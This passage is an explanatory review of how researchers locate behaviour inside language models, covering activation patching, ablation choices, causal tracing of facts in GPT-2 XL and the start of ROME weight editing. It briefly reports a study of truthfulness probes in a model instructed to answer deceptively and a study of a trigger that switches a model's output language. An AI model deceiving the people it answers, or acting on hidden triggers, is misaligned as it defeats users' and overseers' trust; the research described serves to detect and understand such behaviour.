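# Locating behaviour in language models: activation patching, causal tracing and feature interventions

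## What it means to locate a behaviour inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary by how well it fits next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains these scores in terms of the network's internal parts. Much of this research tries to locate behaviours, which means finding the parts that cause a model to, for example, complete a sentence with a certain fact or refuse a request. To find them, researchers change some of the numbers inside the model while it runs and observe the effect on its output.

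Researchers disagree about which parts of a model to change. Some intervene on units built into the network, such as a layer or a single neuron. Others first break a layer's activity into patterns called features, hoping that each feature stands for one thing, and then intervene on those.

### How a transformer completes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle". They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

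The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Needle" becomes "Need" and "le"). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. From there on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds two further vectors to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), also called the feed-forward network.

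An attention head moves information between positions. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each layer. Each head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier token, applies a linear transformation to their residual streams, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Since the model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the last token, "downtown", information about the Space Needle can affect the prediction only if attention heads move it there.

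Inside the MLP layer, one matrix multiplies the incoming vector, a nonlinear function transforms each of the resulting numbers, and a second matrix maps them back to a vector the size of the residual stream. A neuron is one of the hidden units between the two matrices, and its activation is the nonlinear function's output for that unit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer's output as a sum over neurons, $m = \sum_u n_u w_u$, where $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output, scaled by $n_u$. Many newer models add a gating matrix, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, but the layout is otherwise the same.

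After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final token into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The residual stream is a running sum, and the conversion to logits is linear. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector, the logit for "Seattle" is therefore the sum of one contribution from each attention head, each MLP layer and the original embedding.

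An activation is the set of numbers that a part of the model produces while processing one input. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights, which are the entries of the model's matrices, stay fixed after training. The model's components are its attention heads, its MLP layers and the residual stream at one layer and token. Components and neurons are both raw units, meaning that the architecture defines them before any analysis.

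### Logit difference and circuits

To test whether a part matters, an experimenter needs to measure the behaviour as a number. The most common choice is the logit difference, the score of the right next token minus the score of a chosen wrong one, for example logit("Seattle") − logit("Paris"). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other measures because it suits the additive structure of the network. A component that adds 1 to the difference adds about 1 whatever the other components do. The effect on a token's probability, however, depends on where that probability started, so 2 extra logits may raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises the scores of all city names equally, so the measure isolates the choice of city.

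Logit difference can also mislead. An intervention that only damages the model tends to flatten its scores, and if the wrong answer's score started out high, it falls more than the right answer's. The difference then rises although the intervention has restored nothing, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda also look at each logit separately. The choice of measure also affects which parts of the model appear important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the same interventions on factual recall in GPT-2 XL made the last token of the subject appear more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

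Parts of a model seldom produce a behaviour alone. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". A set of units and connections like this is a circuit. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation that is causally responsible for a behaviour. In practice, researchers usually claim only that the set suffices for the behaviour on the prompts they tried, and few claim to have found the smallest such set.

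### Reading an activation and changing it

In the late 2010s, the standard way to study the internals of a language model was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. In the Space Needle example, researchers would collect activations from many prompts about landmarks, label each with the right city and train the classifier on them. If the classifier then predicts the right city for landmarks it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the city, but this does not show that any later part of the model uses it.

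Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find information that a network does not need for its task. They trained small pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the networks' sentence representations with up to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probe's accuracy was almost the same on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy dropped to between 60 and 63 per cent.

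Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further and removed the information. Working with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat a trivial guess. Before the deletion, a probe could tell with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but deleting this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94.2 per cent, against 94.0 before. Deleting part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while deleting an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7. The random deletion is an essential control, since almost any damage to an activation lowers performance. In these runs BERT could see the word it had to predict; with the word hidden, deleting phrase-start information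 lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers than the one they altered, in which case the information they deleted was left over from that processing.

Current models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model chooses the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. A probe on the last layer recovered the right candidate on 74 per cent of these trials, 37 times the chance rate. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes of four models recovered which broader category a concept belongs to, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions the probes identified only weakly affected the words the model produced.

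A failed probe also does not prove that an activation has no effect on a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count objects and swapped activations between pictures with different counts. In the middle layers, swapping the activation at an object's location could flip the predicted count, even though a probe predicted the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, a probe predicted it with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping had no effect. The evidence comes from one small vision model and synthetic pictures, but a single counterexample is enough to establish the point.

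An intervention avoids the problem by changing one activation while holding the prompt and weights fixed. If the output changes, that activation affected it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses Harding's stricter standard, under which an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property. A successful probe is evidence that the activation carries the information, and a drop in performance after the information is deleted is evidence that the model uses it. If shifting activations towards the correct label improves the model's answers, that is evidence that the original activations misrepresented the property.

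### Causal mediation analysis

The logic of these interventions comes from statistics. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which in turn has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery with and without it. To find the natural direct effect, one gives the drug but holds each patient's aspirin at the amount he or she takes without it. For the natural indirect effect one withholds the drug and gives the aspirin that the patient would have taken on it:

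$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(\text{no drug, aspirin as on the drug}) - Y(\text{no drug, aspirin as without it})$$

where $Y$ is recovery. In medicine this quantity is hard to measure directly, since it requires knowing how the same patient behaves both on and off the drug. With a neural network an experimenter can run both conditions on the same input and carry a value from one run over to the other.

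Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models, with a word in the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. In their example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To get the indirect effect of one neuron, they leave "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". In a related test on attention, using sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. Searching for locations is worthwhile because effects can be concentrated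 like this. In the nurse example, however, "man" differs from "nurse" in more than gender, so a neuron that responds to occupations would change as well.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use the same scheme to organise the whole field. For a measure $m$, an input $x$ and an internal unit $z$, the indirect effect is

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

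where $z_1$ is the value the unit takes of its own accord and "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. The formula leaves open what $z$ should be. It can be a neuron, a head, the output of a whole layer, or a direction in activation space that lines up with no single neuron.

Pearl's example also shows how testing units one at a time can miss two parts of a network that work only in combination. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for that patient only together with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

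### Four meanings of "located"

A claim to have located "Seattle" at some layer of GPT-2 XL can mean that information about the city is present there, which a probe can show. It can also mean that the model uses the information there, which requires an intervention to show. Neither claim implies that the information is only at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that transformers may represent the same information redundantly, in places that vary with the input.

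A stronger claim is that the unit itself computes the city, turning "Space Needle" into "Seattle" rather than passing on a result computed earlier. Intervening on the residual stream cannot settle this, because the stream at any layer already contains what all earlier layers added. Researchers have to separate a unit's own contribution from its input, as Meng and colleagues did when they froze the MLP outputs and repeated their measurements.

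The claim can also be that the weights at that place store the fact. Meng and colleagues treated this as a further question, which they tested by editing weights after tracing activations. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, later found that the activation results for a fact are almost no help in predicting which layer's weights are best to edit to change it. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues more generally that a module's activation can matter to a capability that isn't stored in the module's own parameters, and proposes intervening on the weights directly.

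### What the two families of methods change

Raw-activation methods overwrite the activation of a component or neuron, either with a value that carries no information about the prompt, such as zero or an average, or with the value the same unit had on another prompt. Everything the unit encodes changes at once.

Feature methods train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction and a strength. The methods then change the strength of chosen features and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

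The reason for the extra step is superposition, the idea that networks represent more things than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Features still need testing by intervention, just as raw units do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a probe for truthfulness in the model. They ranked features by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap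 was narrower, at 12 per cent against 8.5. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", so the shared features pushed the model towards answering "True", and removing them did not make it more honest.

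## Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means overwriting a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the prompt, then measuring how much worse the model performs. If an attention head seems to matter for naming cities, an experimenter can run the model on many prompts about landmarks, overwrite the head's output each time and compare the predictions with those of the intact model. If the predictions barely change, the model can perform about as well without the head on those prompts. The result depends heavily on the replacement value.

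### What to put in a component's place

To ablate a component, researchers have mostly replaced its activations with zeros, averages or activations from random prompts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed using a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | How well does the model do if the component contributes nothing? |
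| Mean ablation | The component's average activation over the task's prompts | How well does it do if the component always gives its average output? |
| Resample ablation | The component's activation on another prompt, drawn at random | How well does it do if the component's output belongs to a different prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How well could it do, at best, if the component carried no information about the prompt? |

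Setting a head's output to zero can disturb later layers even if the head carried no useful information. The output may stay close to some fixed vector on every prompt, and later layers will have adapted to that vector during training. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, prefer to replace activations with averages or resampled activations, which stay closer to the values a model normally produces. They point out that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the prompts. If every prompt asks for a city, the information that the answer is a city survives the ablation, so the experiment cannot find the components that supply it.

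Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information: a head's output copied from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower may cause later layers to treat the Space Needle as if it stood in Paris, or it may clash with the other activations in a way that never arose in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. Any replacement chosen independently of the prompt deletes everything the component encoded about it, so if one such replacement does more damage than another, the extra damage comes from spoofing. The least harmful replacement then gives the best estimate of deletion:

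$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower expected loss than the best constant, $a^*$. Resampling draws its value at random, so its expected loss is an average over the losses of many values and can't be lower than the loss of the best one. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

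Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a common test. A typical prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 33 per cent of the loss under mean ablation, 18 per cent of that under resampling and 11 per cent of that under zeroing. By their reasoning, at least two thirds of the damage that the older methods measure for a typical component on this task is due to spoofing.

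Optimal ablation does not completely remove spoofing, since every possible value may carry some information to later layers. The constant is also fitted to the task's prompts, so it can preserve or even supply anything that helps on all of them, such as a general push towards names. Li and Janson also argue from a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand for this task. When everything outside the circuit was optimally ablated, the best automatically found circuit of the same size had 29 per cent lower loss than the handmade one. With the other methods, circuits with fewer connections had 84 to 85 per cent lower loss than the handmade one. Li and Janson conclude that the other methods exaggerate the handmade circuit's failings. This conclusion assumes that the circuit's makers had found roughly the right parts.

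### Copying an activation from another prompt

Ablating a component can disturb everything it encodes. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an activation may encode the landmark, the language of the sentence, and the fact that the sentence concerns a location. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over ablation in most situations, because it takes the replacement activation from a closely matched prompt and so preserves the information the two prompts share.

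Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts, record the logit difference, logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), for each, and cache the activations from the clean run.
2. Choose a component and replace its activation in the corrupted run with the cached one.
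3. Rerun the rest of the model, so that every later component that depends on this one computes its activation from the new value.
4. Measure the logit difference again. Repeat from step 2 with the next component.

To make results comparable across prompts, researchers express the change as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

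Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch recovers half the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch left the corrupted logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean one. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model further towards "Rome".

A patch can raise the recovery score by damaging the model. With the same numbers, a patch that only removed the model's preference between the two cities would bring the logit difference to 0 and score (0 + 2) / 6, or about 0.33, without making "Paris" more likely than "Rome".

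The procedure has changed little. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies the same steps to attention heads in models that take images as well as text, using logit difference as the measure.

### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two methods can produce opposite results for the same component.

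Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C affects the output directly. For both A and B, 1 stands for the value in the clean run and 0 for the value in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C = 0, nothing restored | C = 0, behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | C = 1, behaviour restored | C = 1, nothing breaks |

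In the AND circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient, so noising detects it and denoising does not. In the OR circuit, A is sufficient but not necessary, so only denoising detects it. Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C has an effect with both methods. The effects of single components also need not add up to the total effect. For example, denoising A and B separately gives two effects of 0 in the AND circuit and two effects of 1 in the OR circuit.

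The OR circuit is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, where several causes would each have produced the effect alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions of this kind systematically miss such causes. The problem arises in practice because some attention heads take over when another fails.

In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activation already reflects the head's clean output, even though the head stays corrupted. A set of components that restores a behaviour may therefore be only a cross-section of the circuit, with other essential parts upstream.

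Many components in a transformer add to a sum. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an ADDER gate. Both noising and denoising find all of its inputs. The paper proposes running both searches and comparing the connections each one keeps. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The two searches must return about the same number of connections, or the larger set will contain ADDER connections that the smaller one left out.

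Chen and colleagues checked the gate labels by removing connections from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Removing one input of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one input of an OR gate did little damage, and removing two inputs of an ADDER gate did much more than removing one. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect if either input can substitute for the other.

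Searching in one direction also makes the result depend partly on chance. Some automatic searches corrupt components in turn and leave them corrupted if the output does not change. In an OR circuit, a search that starts with A discards it, finds that corrupting B now breaks the behaviour, and reports B alone. If it had started with B, it would have reported A. Chen and colleagues found that circuits from the combined search varied less from run to run, and that removing them from the model did more damage. However, the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour by themselves, because one input per OR gate is enough for that.

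Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the method had shown. Papers commonly describe a patching result as "the" circuit for a behaviour, when the experiment shows only that changing those components shifts the output on average, and other components might do the same. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions as a practical step, but they treat necessity as a claim about a particular prompt. An average over prompts can hide a component that is essential on some of them and irrelevant on the rest.

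### Choosing the pair of prompts

Patching can detect a component only if its activation differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect a political leader or indicate that the answer is a country, which activate the same way in both runs.

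The experimenter can use this to isolate one property at a time. For "The Colosseum is in", a corrupted prompt about the Louvre traces the landmark, while an Italian translation traces the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces which attribute of the landmark the model looks up. Heimersheim and Nanda list similar options for the indirect-object task, where the clean prompt has the names in the order John, Mary, John and the answer is "Mary":

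| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position, which stays the same |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

Zhang and Nanda found that this choice could determine which parts of a known circuit were detected. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured logit difference, they detected only one of the circuit's three name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output, but three of the four heads that control where the name movers attend. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, they detected all three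 name movers and none of the controlling heads. Either change alone would have revealed about half the circuit.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, concludes that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random name rather than simply producing the right name. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ only slightly, which helps narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the hypothesis covers.

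The two prompts usually need the same number of tokens, because patching copies an activation to the same position in the other run. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models cope with damaged text, had to exclude from its patching experiments the types of damage that changed the token count. Li and Janson add that some behaviours, especially general ones, may have no suitable pair of prompts.

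### Noise or token replacement

Instead of using a second prompt, researchers can add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, as Meng and colleagues did when tracing facts. Zhang and Nanda compared this with token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings.

One experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL compared two ways of corrupting the prompt, adding noise and replacing tokens. It restored the MLP activations at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with token replacement on 145 pairs of prompts. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were restored together. With noise, restoring layers together also produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times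 as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately, so the result describes a group of layers and may not hold for any one of them.

Token replacement sometimes locates behaviour more clearly than noise does. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave a peak up to four times as concentrated as noise did, though the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. On another task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. The two methods picked out largely different attention heads, and those found by token replacement agreed better with the heads that other researchers had identified by more elaborate methods.

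Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they found some evidence for this in the indirect-object task. On clean prompts, the name movers placed 58 per cent of their attention on the right name. Token replacement switched the roles of the two names but kept this pattern. Noise split the attention, with 26 per cent on the right name and 21 per cent on the other. When they restored the heads that control the name movers, the normalised logit difference returned to 1.04 under token replacement but only to 0.49 under noise. Noise also made one early head appear harmful to the task, although previous work had shown that it helps.

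Later comparisons support this, though they cover few models. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a trigger that makes a model switch from English to French. It compares corrupting the trigger with noise to replacing it with neutral words, using the same 30 prompts for both. Restoring activations recovered much less of the behaviour after noise than after neutral words. In a test of switching the trigger off, noise gave scores above 100 per cent because it suppressed both French and English.

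Li and Janson tried a different remedy in tests of factual recall, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2 per cent after noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem unimportant, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. The method needs no second prompt, but the experimenter has to train the constant.

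### Probability or logit difference

Some attention heads lower the score of the right answer, and Zhang and Nanda found that measuring patching effects by probability can miss these harmful heads. When they changed the second "John" in the prompt to "Mary", the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The effects of all heads had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, and the threshold for detecting a harmful head was two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027. One of the two known harmful heads scored −0.022 and was missed, while logit difference detected both. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and probability detected neither head. Logit difference could still detect them because logits can fall below zero.

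The measure also affected where factual recall seemed to happen. With token replacement, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so by logit difference the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last token, which Meng and colleagues had singled out.

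Heimersheim and Nanda also discuss metrics that don't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison. The logarithm of the right answer's probability stops rising once the model is nearly certain, even if its confidence keeps growing. Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the others, so the whole effect can be attributed to whichever component happens to produce that final change. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the full distribution over next tokens with that of the clean run. It detects harmful components, but also changes unrelated to the behaviour.

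### Practical advice and later revisions

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large parts, such as the residual stream at each layer, and moving to heads or neurons once the relevant region is clear. While exploring, they patch components one at a time and use several measures, at least one of which should be continuous and roughly linear in the logits. To confirm a circuit, they noise everything outside it at once and check that the behaviour remains. Accuracy is an acceptable measure at this stage because they are testing whether the model still answers correctly.

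Later work has mostly followed this advice. *MIB* uses logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, while noting that no measure is perfect. Its results on replacement values are harder to reconcile with Li and Janson's. It searched for circuits using a fast approximation to patching, replacing activations with those from a paired prompt, with averages or with optimal constants. It then scored each circuit by how far its behaviour departed from the full model's, with 0 as the ideal. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, paired prompts scored 0.03, averages 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30.

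However, the scoring itself used paired prompts, which gave an advantage to circuits found with them. *MIB* also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, against which search results can be checked. The order reversed on this model, with averages scoring 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and paired prompts 0.73 at distinguishing the circuit's connections from the rest (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

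Miller and colleagues doubt that a single correct method exists. They compared seven earlier patching studies and found that no two made the same choices about what to replace, with which values, at which tokens and in which direction. In their own tests, small changes to these choices often greatly changed how well a published circuit seemed to account for the model's behaviour. They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task a circuit has to perform, and ask researchers to state exactly what they claim a circuit does.

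## Causal tracing and where a fact is stored

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores clean activations one place at a time. Meng and colleagues introduced it to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store these facts, and supported this conclusion by editing the weights of one such layer. Later studies have disputed whether tracing can show where a fact is stored.

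### How causal tracing works

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in downtown" and "Seattle". They prompt the model with the subject and relation, and measure the probability it gives the object. They use denoising, but instead of a second prompt, they add noise of three standard deviations to the subject's embeddings. In the restored run, they keep the noise but set the residual stream at one token and layer to its value from the clean run.

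Two differences summarise the outcome:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Here $P(o)$ is the probability of the object $o$. The total effect is how much the noise lowers $P(o)$, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one activation raises it again. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise to one standard deviation, the total effect became too small to distinguish the contributions of different locations.

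### Results in GPT-2 XL

The main experiment used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, drawn from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true facts with false alternatives. The average probability of the correct object was 27.0 per cent in the clean run and about 8.5 per cent in the run corrupted with noise, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the total effect. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact raised the probability to 19.5 per cent, about 11 points above the corrupted run, so the best layer varies between facts.

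The effect at the subject was the new finding. The residual stream also had strong effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which was expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

To separate the contributions of MLP and attention layers, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of each type separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, about a fifth of the network. At the last subject token, the largest average effect was 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

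Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers at the last subject token contribute to the answer. They restored the residual stream at that token but froze its MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer then no longer helped recover the correct answer, while restoring a higher layer still did. A low-layer activation therefore seems to need the MLP layers above it to affect the answer, and those MLPs have already contributed by the higher layers. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between low and higher layers.

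Meng and colleagues used these results to form the localised factual association hypothesis. In their account, middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add properties of the subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

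Some individual traces do not fit this account. When the model predicted the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive activations were at "Windows" rather than at the last word, "Player". Its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on the word "Madame", so it may have guessed from the title without recalling anything about her.

### From restoring an activation to storing a fact

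The inference from tracing to storage has four steps:

1. Restoring an activation at the last subject token brings back the answer, so it carries information on which the answer depends.
2. Restoring MLP outputs there also helps, and freezing them blocks the effect of lower layers, so the MLP layers compute that information.
3. An MLP layer computes its output from its input and its weights. If the input only identifies the subject, the weights must supply the link to Seattle.
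4. If those weights store the fact, editing them should change the fact, and should work better than editing weights elsewhere.

An activation can restore the answer without containing it. For example, restoring the embeddings of all the subject's tokens would undo the noise and bring the answer back completely, even if the embeddings contained nothing about Seattle. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that causal tracing determines what an activation represents almost wholly from how the model uses it, and hardly at all from the information it carries. The argument therefore depends on the freezing experiment, which separates activations that merely identify the subject from those whose effect no longer depends on the MLP layers.

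However, that experiment may underestimate attention. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token usually had the largest effects. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers had large effects too. Yet in Qwen2.5-1.5B, freezing the layers with the most concentrated effects reduced the indirect effect by 84 per cent for MLP layers and only 8 per cent for attention layers.

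Choe and colleagues then set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were related to the subject. In the Qwen models, removing early attention layers greatly reduced this count. Choe and colleagues suggest that when one attention layer is frozen, information can still reach the token through others, whereas blocking an MLP layer directly interrupts processing at that token. The count includes any token related to the subject, so it does not test recall of a particular fact. Even so, the experiment weakens the argument that attention must play a minor role if freezing it has little effect.

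The position of the last subject token also limits what the model can retrieve there. GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so the MLP layers at "Needle" have no information from the later words "is in downtown" about which property the prompt will ask for. Whatever they retrieve must therefore be useful for many possible questions about the Space Needle. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) takes up this idea by looking for neurons tied to one entity across many relations. It tests whether these neurons give access to the entity's facts, and whether they also respond to its aliases, misspellings and names in other languages.

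### Editing weights as confirmation

To test whether the MLP weights store facts, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over several contexts. An optimiser finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer when the layer outputs it. ROME then changes the matrix so that the key produces this value:

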